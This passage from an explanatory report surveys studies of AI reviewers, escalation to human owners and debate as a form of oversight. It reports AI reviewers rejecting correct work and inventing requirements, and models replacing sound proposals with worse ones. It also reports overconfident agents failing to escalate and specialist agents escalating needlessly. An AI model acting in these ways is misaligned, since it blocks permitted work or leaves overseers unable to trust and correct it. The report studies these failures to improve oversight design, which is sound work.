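The original instructions asked the reviewer for a recommendation every time. The reviewer could recommend the existing proposal, but the format may have encouraged it to pick something else. Ali therefore repeated 48 of the policy tasks with instructions that explicitly let the reviewer keep the proposal, replace it with a better option, or escalate if it couldn't verify the comparison.

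Qwen now kept all 48 correct proposals, but it also kept all 48 improvable ones and 19 of the 48 that broke the requirement, so it avoided spoiling good work partly by changing fewer proposals. Mistral still replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones, three of which broke the requirement. It was more useful on the other proposals. It made 47 of the 48 violating ones meet the requirement and turned 30 of the 48 improvable ones into the best option, although it introduced five new violations.

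Adding the gate to these reviews did not change Qwen's results. For Mistral, it saved all 48 correct proposals and prevented the five new violations, but it also prevented the 30 improvements.

Neither model escalated in any of the 288 reviews, though both made many mistakes. They copied the required figures correctly every time, so their mistakes came from judging the options rather than reading the data. A system that relies on reviewers to escalate the cases they are unsure about may therefore escalate none.

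### What the gate cannot check

The evidence gate suits requirements that a program can verify, such as a budget limit or an agent's permissions. It would not have helped the online shop, because the data reviewer couldn't prove its suspicion about the invoicing job. Under a strict gate, its objection would have failed and the deletion would have gone ahead.

A well-founded suspicion can still justify a pause while someone looks for the evidence. Ali suggests letting reviewers act alone on verifiable violations and sending other changes to a vote, a human or a more expensive check, but did not test this combination.

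If a program can check a requirement, it can also reject violating proposals without a reviewer. The reviewer is then useful mainly for finding a repair. Asking the reviewer for a longer record does not reliably improve that repair. When Ali required one more figure in each policy review, Mistral's success rate at correcting violating proposals fell from 100% to 85.4%, and the program could not read 38 of Mistral's 288 responses.

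### How many faults do AI code reviewers miss?

Software development offers the most evidence on how reviewers perform outside artificial tasks. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million code changes written by AI agents and found that 248,641 of them (8.8%) had received at least one AI review. In 208,145 cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

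Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested how many bugs such reviewers find. They traced 1,000 developer-confirmed bugs in open-source projects to the changes that introduced them, then had an agent review each change without being told that it contained a bug. In its five highest-ranked comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. Opus 5's top comment alone identified about 42%, so a system that allows only the first comment to block a change would let through many bugs that the reviewer had found.

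The reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. Their scores fell by up to 25.5% on two collections of private company code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. The invoicing job is an example of a problem that the changed lines don't reveal, since nothing in the proposed deletion shows that another system reads the column.

Older reviewers with less access to the code found far fewer faults. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.2, on 174 changes with known defects. The models worked from the text of the change without tools, and the best found about a third of the defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1%, even though the judging models rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. Pereira and colleagues advise against letting such agents decide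 which changes go through.

### How many objections are wrong?

Neither of these tests measures false objections. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both false objections and missed faults by giving models a correct and a faulty solution to the same small programming task. The models could not run the code. Some prompts asked only whether the solution met the task description, while others also asked for an explanation and a corrected version if it did not. The table shows results on HumanEval.

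| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted, verdict only | Faulty code accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

When asked for reasons and a fix, all four models missed fewer faults but rejected much more correct code, and GPT-4o rejected almost three times as much. In nearly half of the false objections, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without an example that could prove it. In another 14.1%, it invented a requirement. If every objection must include a reason, a person or a program therefore needs to check that reason. Jin and Chen propose running tests on both the original code and the reviewer's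 fix, which works much like an evidence gate.

These models are older than the best reviewers in Yang and colleagues' test, and a reviewer that can run the code should make fewer unfounded claims. Records from real projects are more recent but harder to interpret. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 AI review comments and found that developers had marked 72.9% of Copilot's as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But developers can mark a comment as resolved without agreeing with it, or act on it and leave it open, as they had in 114 of 470 open discussions the researchers read. In 67 of the others, the AI's suggestion was wrong, and in 112 the developers had written the code that way on purpose.

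Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used a stricter measure and checked whether the suggested code ended up in the project. It did for 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. Among 383 rejected AI suggestions that had drawn a reply, 28.7% were incorrect. For another 24.0%, the developer fixed the code differently, which suggests that the reviewer had often found a real problem but not the best solution.

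### How likely must an objection be to be right?

The comparison of hours lost that sets the default for a stalled proposal also shows how reliable an objection must be to block one. If a faulty change loses H hours and holding back a sound one loses D hours, the objection's chance of being right must be greater than D / (H + D). With the shop's figures, that is about 2% for an ordinary change and 33% for an urgent repair.

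Suppose the shop's reviewer made errors at GPT-4o's rates in the table, and 20 of every 100 proposals were faulty. When asked only for a verdict, it would object to about 20 faulty and 21 sound proposals, so 48% of its objections would be right. With the longer prompt, it would object to 20 faulty and 59 sound ones, and only 25% would be right. Its objections should block an urgent repair under the first prompt but not under the second. Objections under either prompt could block ordinary changes, though the owner would then have to release many sound proposals. With several reviewers, the calculation also depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

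### Stopping a proposal is safer than rewriting it

A reviewer may be reliable enough to block a proposal but not to change it. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reports that a stronger verifier did not prevent the repair model from damaging correct work. Finding a fault and fixing it safely are separate skills, so a designer should test both before letting a reviewer replace a proposal.

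Reviewers also differ in how readily they use such power. In *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, reviewers could rewrite a judge model's decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of those it reviewed, and Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%. The two may have reviewed different decisions, and the figures don't show how many rewrites were improvements.

Repeated revision adds to the risk. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B repair 30 small programs and made it keep revising even after it had succeeded. When it had up-to-date test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two. The second revision must have broken at least 18% of the programs that were already correct.

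Outdated objections are especially harmful. When Gao and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model a correct program with an error report from an earlier version, the model broke the program in 34 of 135 cases, compared with 4 of 135 when the report was current. Reviewers should therefore state which version each objection applies to, and the objection should lapse if the fault is no longer there. Gao and colleagues also tried a rule that accepted a revision only if it passed a further test and otherwise kept the last good version. The rule prevented all the observed damage to correct programs but led to fewer repairs of faulty ones, much like Ali's gate.

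A precise objection can reduce the number of rounds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that telling coding agents once which tests failed helped about as much as telling them over three rounds that their work was wrong. But a round of repairs also raised the breakage rate for working features by 3 to 9 points.

Few figures seem to exist on how often AI reviewers keep authors revising endlessly, but designers already guard against it. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project to write computer-checked proofs, limits its automated repair loop to five iterations. A revised change doesn't trigger a new review, because that could start an endless loop. As a result, the reviewer may not see a fault introduced by the repair.

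### When another agent has the final say

A designer can let a senior agent read all the reviews and decide, instead of making an objection binding. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested whether eight models would take a well-argued minority view seriously in this role. They used 118 past submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. For each submission, one agent read the paper, four reviews and the researchers' reply and made a recommendation. A second agent with the same material made the final decision.

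In the main test, three reviewers argued against the conference's actual decision in generic reviews. The fourth supported that decision and cited specific parts of the paper. The final decision followed the majority 48% of the time, with rates ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

Following the majority was not always a mistake, because the conference's decision may have been wrong. When the models saw only the paper, they disagreed with that decision 31% of the time. The generic reviews therefore account for about 17 points of the 48% average rate, though they account for none of Opus 5's rate and 47 points of GLM-5.3's. Removing the reviewers' numerical scores hardly changed the results. When two specific reviews opposed two generic ones, the models tended to favour the specific side, so they did notice better arguments. But four of the models followed the generic majority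 in 28% of decisions when it was 2:1 and in 62% when it was 4:1.

Telling the agents to judge for themselves and not count votes lowered the overall rate from 48% to 28%. It also lowered their agreement with well-argued majorities from 99% to 91%. Adding a second senior agent had little effect. Without the extra instructions, the final decision matched the first agent's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases.

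The agents did much better with facts they could check. In another test, they ruled on past court cases in which a lawyer's argument misstated the case's history, while the court record gave the correct version. Only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the error, though some models may have remembered the case instead of checking the record.

The agents were less careful with uncertainty. When they wrote reports based on evidence to parliamentary inquiries, they often cited a witness's claim but left out both limitations the witness had attached to it, such as a small sample. This happened with 20% to 65% of cited claims, depending on the model, although human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as an omission. In the shop, a senior agent could make the opposite mistake and shorten the data reviewer's objection to "possible invoicing issue". The engineer then wouldn't learn that nobody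 had checked accounting's server, which is the reason to make the phone call.

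## When should a dispute go to a human?

A dispute is worth escalating to a human when the expected harm from letting the agents decide outweighs the time and effort of a review. Making that comparison requires an estimate of how likely the agents are to be right. Neither their confidence nor their disagreement is a reliable sign of when to escalate on its own, because most models misjudge their own accuracy and agents that make the same mistake don't disagree about it.

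### The escalation threshold

An agent that acts on its own decision risks an error, while an agent that escalates uses the owner's time even if its decision was right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn this choice into a threshold. Let p be the agent's chance of being right. Escalating is cheaper than acting when:

cost of review < (1 − p) × cost of error

Rearranging this gives the rule to escalate when:

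p < 1 − cost of review / cost of error

Suppose that in the online shop, the engineer's review of a database change costs $50 and a wrong change costs $1,000. The threshold is then 1 − 50/1,000, or 95%. An agent with a 90% chance of being right would lose $100 on average by acting, which is more than the review costs, so it should ask. At 97% it would lose only $30 on average and should go ahead. The threshold would rise to 99.5% if a wrong change cost $10,000 and fall to 50% if it cost $100, so it makes little sense to use the same threshold for every kind of decision.

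The threshold for sending a dispute to a human is stricter than the one for a binding objection because a human review costs $50 whether or not the proposal was sound, while blocking a proposal does harm only if it was sound.

The rule so far assumes that the engineer always decides correctly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) subtracts the reviewer's own error rate from the threshold. If 5% of the changes the engineer reviews still turn out wrong, the shop's threshold falls from 95% to 90%. If waiting for the review also costs the shop $100, the total cost of a review rises to $150 and the threshold falls another 10 points, to 80%. Which disputes should go to owners therefore depends partly on how well and how quickly they decide.

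### What overconfidence does to the rule

Suppose an agent overestimates its chance of being right by 10 points. With a threshold of 95%, it asks for help only when its true chance is below 85%, so changes with a true chance between 85% and 95% go ahead without review. If they are spread evenly over that range, each loses $100 on average, twice the price of the review.

An agent that underestimates itself by 10 points would escalate everything, including changes that are certain to be right. For changes with a true chance of being right between 95% and 100%, the shop would pay $50 per review to avoid an average loss of $25. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a larger constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost.

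A designer who knows an agent's constant bias can subtract it from the agent's estimates, but real models do not seem to have one constant bias.

### How readily do models escalate?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, and which of two movies a user would rate higher. Each prompt included a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

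Every model escalated less as the hinted accuracy rose, but the models started from very different escalation rates. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results to find what they call its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
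| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A model with a threshold above 100% would, according to the fitted line, escalate most cases even with perfect accuracy. Model size does not explain the differences. The larger Qwen model is 25 points more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

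None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the basic prompt did not specify how much harm an error would do or how much work a review would take. The thresholds reflected very different assumptions about both. A designer who replaces one model with another could therefore double the owner's workload, or remove most of her oversight, without changing the instructions.

To estimate how accurate the models believed they were, the researchers removed the hint. If a model then escalated as often as it had when the hint indicated 90% accuracy, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The measure is indirect, and it is rough for models whose escalation rates did not fall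 steadily as the indicated accuracy rose.

Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments, so subtracting one fixed number from its estimates could not correct both.

Models' confidence in their own accuracy was largely separate from how often they escalated. Mixtral gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy but still escalated most of the time. A designer needs to measure both on the task at hand.

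### Teaching a model when to ask

The obvious remedy is to tell the model how bad mistakes are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which puts the correct threshold for acting at 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice between acting and escalating.

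| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes to improve. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and the two effects cancelled out. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and improved most with both.

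The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on written examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the movie task, which was not in its training data.

The hint makes this result less impressive because it supplied the hardest part of the calculation. Without it, the trained model made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and its overall score on two of the tasks fell to about 84%. When an error carried four times the penalty of escalating, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it the arithmetic but not how often it was right. In a real dispute nobody gives the agent that number, and a program can do the arithmetic without training.

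A program that decides when to escalate doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to ask, but it still needs a trustworthy confidence score. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often AI judges are wrong despite a confidence of at least 0.9. For Qwen3.5 27B, the share was 7.8% on RewardBench and 19.3% on JudgeBench, which both test whether a judge picks the better of two replies. On HaluEval, which tests whether a judge can spot made-up content, the model was that confident in all 3,000 of its judgements and wrong in 459 of them, so a rule that escalates below 0.9 would have sent none of those errors to a human.

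Another possible trigger is a verdict of "cannot tell". *READY or Not* (2026) warns that such a verdict doesn't necessarily call for review, since it may be the correct answer when a medical record lacks the necessary data. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, sending every such case to a human did not waste effort. Averaged over 496 versions of the rule, 48.9% of cases went to review, compared with 53.0% when confidence was the only trigger.

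### Is disagreement a good alarm?

When several agents already review each proposal, the system can detect disagreement without extra reviews. Under a simple rule, it would act on unanimous verdicts and escalate the rest to a human. How well this works depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes.

This example uses the shop's three reviewers from the discussion of vetoes. Of every 100 proposed changes, 20 are faulty, and each reviewer objects to 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. The table shows the rule's results if the reviewers err independently, if their errors have the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured among nine models, and if they always give the same verdict.

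| Reviewers | Split verdicts per 100 changes | Faulty share of split verdicts | Faults that all three approve, per 100 changes | Faulty share of unanimous approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 31.2 | 31% | 0.2 | 0.3% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 19.0 | 31% | 1.7 | 2.5% |
| Always the same verdict | 0 | none | 4.0 | 5.3% |

The alarm works very well when the reviewers are independent. The engineer sees 31 changes, nearly a third of them faulty, and almost no fault goes unnoticed. With correlated reviewers she sees only 19 changes, but more faults get past all three reviewers, as with the vetoes.

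Three AI reviewers that always agree never escalate a change to the human, yet 5.3% of the changes they approve are faulty. If her review costs $50 and an error costs $1,000, she should check any change with more than a 5% risk of being faulty. She should therefore check every change they approve.

Agents that report probabilities instead of verdicts pose the same problem. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) considers a system that combines two reports on whether an answer is faulty and asks for a review if the combined risk exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from a faulty answer. Suppose two of the shop's reviewers start from the 20% base rate and each put the risk of a change at 8%. If they examined different evidence, Bayes' rule gives a combined risk of about 3%, and the change can go ahead. If they examined the same evidence, the risk is still 8%, and the engineer should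 see the change. The reports are identical in both cases, so the system also needs information about which evidence each reviewer examined.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

Some disagreements would remain even if no agent had made a mistake. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for them in content moderation, where reasonable people often differ over what a platform should remove. Five agents, all running GPT-5.4 Nano, each decided whether to keep or remove 1,000 comments from a collection on hate speech and wrote a justification for each decision. Their prompts told them to focus on harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law.

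A program converted the justifications into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured their average similarity. The agents counted as agreeing if at least four of the five made the same decision. Combining these two measures gives four patterns. The last column shows how much the comments' original human raters disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Comments | Average human disagreement |
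|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Opposed | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Opposed | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about comments where the agents gave similar reasons for opposite decisions. One example is a comment complaining that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying everything "we" built. The agents noticed much the same things, including a reference to a group, degrading language and a political context. Those focused on harm and community norms wanted to remove it, while those focused on free expression and the law wanted to keep it.

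More evidence may not settle such a dispute. If the agents already agree on what the comment contains but disagree on whether protecting a group matters more than protecting political speech, someone with authority has to choose. Models working alone also tend to escalate this kind of decision. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested on ethical dilemmas about self-driving cars escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, with or without a hint about accuracy.

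The dispute over the tax numbers in the shop is about a fact. The data reviewer and its colleagues give quite different reasons, and a phone call to accounting would settle it. Suppose instead that the reviewers all knew no system reads the column, but one wanted to keep it for a possible tax audit and another wanted to delete it to protect customers' privacy. They would then have a conflict of values, which the owner would need to decide. The factual dispute only needs someone who can find out the answer, possibly another agent with access to the server.

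Similar reasons are only weak evidence of such a conflict. Wawer and Chudziak point out that nobody knows who "these people" are, so missing context could also explain the split over that comment. The written justifications also may not reflect how the agents reached their decisions. The prompts told the agents to care about different things, which partly built in the conflict the experiment was meant to detect.

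To test the pattern as an alarm, the researchers tried to pick out the quarter of comments that people disagreed about most. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that an alarm scores a randomly chosen contested comment higher than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect alarm gives 1.

The pattern of reasons and decisions scored 0.72, a modest improvement over the 0.66 for vote entropy, which measures only how evenly the five votes split. A single agent's stated confidence scored 0.61. A classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement scored 0.73, about the same as the pattern. The improvement over vote entropy depends on the agents' different perspectives. With five identical prompts, the pattern worked slightly worse than measuring how much the justifications differed.

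The number of disagreements may matter more in practice than these scores. The agents failed to reach four votes out of five on 762 of the 1,000 comments, though the sample was not typical of everyday posts. A platform that escalated every such split would overwhelm its moderators. The agents gave similar reasons for opposite decisions on only 127 comments.

People disagreed more about comments where the agents agreed for similar reasons than about those where the agents agreed for different reasons, even though Wawer and Chudziak consider the first group suitable for automatic decisions. With only 41 such comments, this could be a fluke, but it fits the worry about shared mistakes, since five prompts for one model can easily produce the same argument five times. The experiment also measured whether people disagreed, not whether the agents were wrong, and a comment can divide the public but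 still have a clear answer under a platform's rules.

### Which questions deserve the owner's time?

If the owner can't review every case above the threshold, she should start with those that have the highest expected loss. Suppose the engineer has time for one more review. One change has a 70% chance of being right and could cost $200 if it's wrong, so the expected loss is $60. Another has a 98% chance of being right but could cost $10,000 if it's wrong, so the expected loss is $200. She should review the second, even though the agents are much more confident in it.

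The human reviewer may not need to examine the whole change. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) ask which parts of a case a human should judge when an AI has already assessed all of them. They used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR and divided each review into ten aspects, such as evidence, originality and clarity. A cheap model scored every aspect. A statistical model then combined those scores with human judgements on a few aspects to predict the paper's average reviewer score.

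Under a linear model, the value of asking a human about one aspect is:

(effect on the outcome)² × (variation in human judgement that the AI does not predict)

How much a human judgement adds is different from how much the human and the AI disagree. If an AI rates the clarity of every paper one point too high, it disagrees with people every time, but a program can subtract the point. If it gives every paper nearly the same score for evidence, you can't tell from its scores which papers have good evidence, so a human judgement adds a lot.

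Asking humans about three well-chosen aspects of a paper worked about as well as asking about all ten. With GPT-5-mini as the AI, predictions missed the average reviewer score by 0.475 points when they used human judgements on three aspects, 0.481 when they used all ten, and about 0.70 when they used only the AI's scores. When the researchers instead asked about the aspects on which they expected the AI and the humans to differ most, the error was 0.08 to 0.14 points larger with two questions per paper. This is another reason not to use disagreement to decide where people are needed.

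The same three aspects, evidence, originality and significance, were best for every paper, so a fixed list worked as well as the learned rule. This suggests that the shop could keep a short list of questions that always go to the engineer, such as whether any system outside the shop's own code reads the data.

These results are probably optimistic. A language model extracted the "human" judgements from old reviews, rather than reviewers answering the selected questions, and the system had to predict the scores in those same reviews. When Tan and colleagues took the judgements from one review and the scores from the others, judgements on two aspects still closed 86% to 94% of the gap between using the AI's scores alone and combining them with all ten human judgements.

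The method can also miss rare problems. It never selected ethics, because at most 3.8% of reviews discussed it and the human judgements hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend that a person always judge such aspects, regardless of the formula's result, and found that this barely changed the predictions.

They also recommend that a human fully review some randomly chosen cases. This is the most direct defence against the shared mistakes in the table of reviewers, because a random check doesn't depend on any agent flagging a problem.

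### Asking a stronger model first

A dispute can go to another model before it goes to a human. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* describes a system in which a small model answers first, a larger model takes over if the small one is not confident enough, and a human expert decides if the models abstain.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies when a small model should hand over in the middle of a task. The threshold is the same as before, with two additions for the helper's reliability and the work the small model still has to do. The small model should hand over when its chance of success is below:

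helper's chance of success − cost of handing over / cost of error + cost of finishing / cost of error

If handing over costs $50, an error costs $1,000 and the helper is right 90% of the time, the small model should hand over when its chance of being right is below 85%. If finishing the task would cost another $20, the threshold rises to 87%. This rule compares handing over now with finishing alone. Shaikh also derives a better rule that allows for waiting, because the next few steps may show whether the small model is on the right track.

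Shaikh tested a simplified version on 257 short programming tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B solved 62.3% of them alone, and the 7B model solved 80.9%. A program estimated the small model's chance of success from how uncertain it was about each word or symbol it wrote. When this estimate fell below 50%, the larger model took over. The handover happened on 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and raised accuracy to 74.7%. Letting the small model finish before deciding whether to hand over used about 43% more tokens for the same accuracy.

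The whole process generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone, but it may have used more computation, because each token from the 7B model takes several times as much as one from the 1.5B model. Shaikh also gives no token count for using the 7B model on every task, an approach that would have been more accurate than any of the mixtures at that budget.

The larger model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one got wrong (44.3%), so even perfect escalation between them could have solved only 83.3% of all tasks. A stronger model from the same family fails on many of the same tasks as the weaker one, so its approval is no substitute for a human check on high-stakes decisions.

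Confident mistakes also lower accuracy. In a simulation, Shaikh made some of the small model's failures look exactly like successes. When 30% of failures were disguised this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. As with the correlated reviewers, the system escalated less often when it needed more help.

Choosing the right model at the start may work better than escalating. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, a simple program that picked a model before any model answered beat the best escalation scheme on four of five datasets, probably because escalation always runs the small model first. In the shop, no model has access to accounting's server, so the dispute over the tax numbers should go straight to the engineer.

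### When teams escalate too much

Adding reviewers can also produce unnecessary escalations. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) uses 600 scenarios based on public reports from fields such as aviation and emergency management. In each scenario, a supervisor or colleague makes a request, and the agent must cooperate, refuse or escalate. Each request has four versions, some with added urgency, authority or social pressure, making 2,400 cases in total.

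Eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small open ones, handled the cases in three setups. In the first, a single agent decided alone. In the second, the agent first read advice from one specialist that had considered policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight. In the third, three specialists each considered one of these concerns and saw one another's views if they disagreed, before a final agent decided. The table shows averages over the eight models. An escalation is unneeded if the correct response was to cooperate or refuse.

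| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Unneeded escalations |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| One specialist and a final agent | 59.9% | 15.8% |
| Three specialists and a final agent | 55.5% | 28.3% |

If each escalation costs $50, the unneeded ones would cost about $190 per 100 such requests with one agent and $1,410 with three specialists. However, a low rate of unneeded escalations is not always a sign of good judgement. Working alone, Qwen2.5-7B made no unneeded escalations but made the correct decision only 40.8% of the time.

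The increase comes partly from the design, since each specialist looked for one kind of reason not to cooperate. Removing the oversight specialist cut Phi-4's rate from 41.9% to 22.7%. The final agents also often followed a lone specialist, depending on the model and the recommendation. When only one specialist wanted to escalate, Mistral Small escalated 69.8% of the time, but it followed a lone recommendation to cooperate only 0.2% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B followed 89.6% of lone refusals, and Llama 3.2 3B followed 80.5% of lone recommendations to cooperate.

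A majority vote among the specialists would have escalated less for most models, but it would not have made better decisions. When the specialists disagreed, the final agent was more accurate than the majority for all eight models, usually by 1 to 17 points, so some specialists who dissented alone were evidently right.

The shop's data reviewer is also the only agent calling for escalation, and it has detected something the others could not see. If a human review costs $50 and an error costs $1,000, escalating whenever a single agent calls for it saves money as long as more than one in 20 of those reviews prevents a wrong change. The shop can check that rate in its own records before deciding that its agents escalate too often.

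## Does the human owner decide well once a dispute arrives?

Escalation helps only if the owner decides better than the agents would have, but she often knows less about the subject. In experiments, people in this position usually judged better after hearing two opposing sides than after hearing one adviser, but still made many mistakes. The owner's time is also limited, and delays grow much longer as the number of disputes approaches what she can handle.

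### Debate in front of a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through debate when people cannot check their answers directly. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Unlike agents in a debate among peers, these two compete, and neither helps decide the outcome.

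In one example from Irving and colleagues, two agents debate where someone should go on vacation. One suggests Alaska, and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point she can assess, rather than compare every destination. This works if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say has to be tested in each setting.

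In theory, debate could let a judge settle questions far beyond her own ability. Suppose an agent says how many prime numbers there are below a million. It must also say how many are in the lower half of that range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too. The opponent points out which, and the agent must then divide that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The argument assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake in the final check.

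In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", two agents saw a whole handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was by revealing one pixel at a time. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only the revealed pixels. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, and real disputes seldom offer evidence that reliable.

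### When the debaters know more than the judge

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with language models and human judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each debater defended one of two answers for three rounds. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story.

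People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after hearing a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and 60% with no help. Model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% under the same three conditions. People were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. When people chose wrongly after a debate, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

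*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine kinds of question, including mathematics, logic and images. All the judges were models used in place of people. When only the debaters could read the source text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but judges that could read the text did better. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone, and sometimes made the answers worse. Using three rounds of debate instead of one did not improve the results.

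Debate therefore helps most when the judge lacks information that the debaters can quote to her and that she can trust. If the owner has time to read a short document, the agents should send it to her along with their arguments.

### People judging difficult claims

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, nobody had a prior opinion about the story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested a harder case by having 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a similar experiment on little-known scientific and technical developments, in which about half the people started with a false belief about the topic.

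The table shows how often judges were right before and after hearing the AI advisers. For Khan and colleagues, the first figure comes from separate judges who had no help. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Experiment | Judges | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
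| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate helped people in all three experiments, but in the last one their accuracy afterward was only a little above chance. Having several people judge each debate and weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not raise accuracy further.

Model judges are a poor guide to how well people will judge. On the scientific claims, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before the debate and 78.9% after it, though the drop could be due to chance. It still did much better than the people, probably because it already knew many of the facts and nobody had selected it for holding false beliefs. That knowledge wouldn't help with the online shop's dispute, where nobody has checked what runs on accounting's server.

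People's confidence helped predict whether they were right. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. On the scientific claims, people with that much confidence were right only 74% of the time. An owner who still feels unsure after reading both sides should probably look for more evidence before she decides.

### How one adviser misleads

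Rahman and colleagues also measured how often people who started out right changed their minds when an adviser argued for the wrong answer. In 140 such sessions, only 49.3% of people were still right at the end. Good advice had a stronger effect. When the adviser argued for the right answer, 74.7% of people who started out wrong switched.

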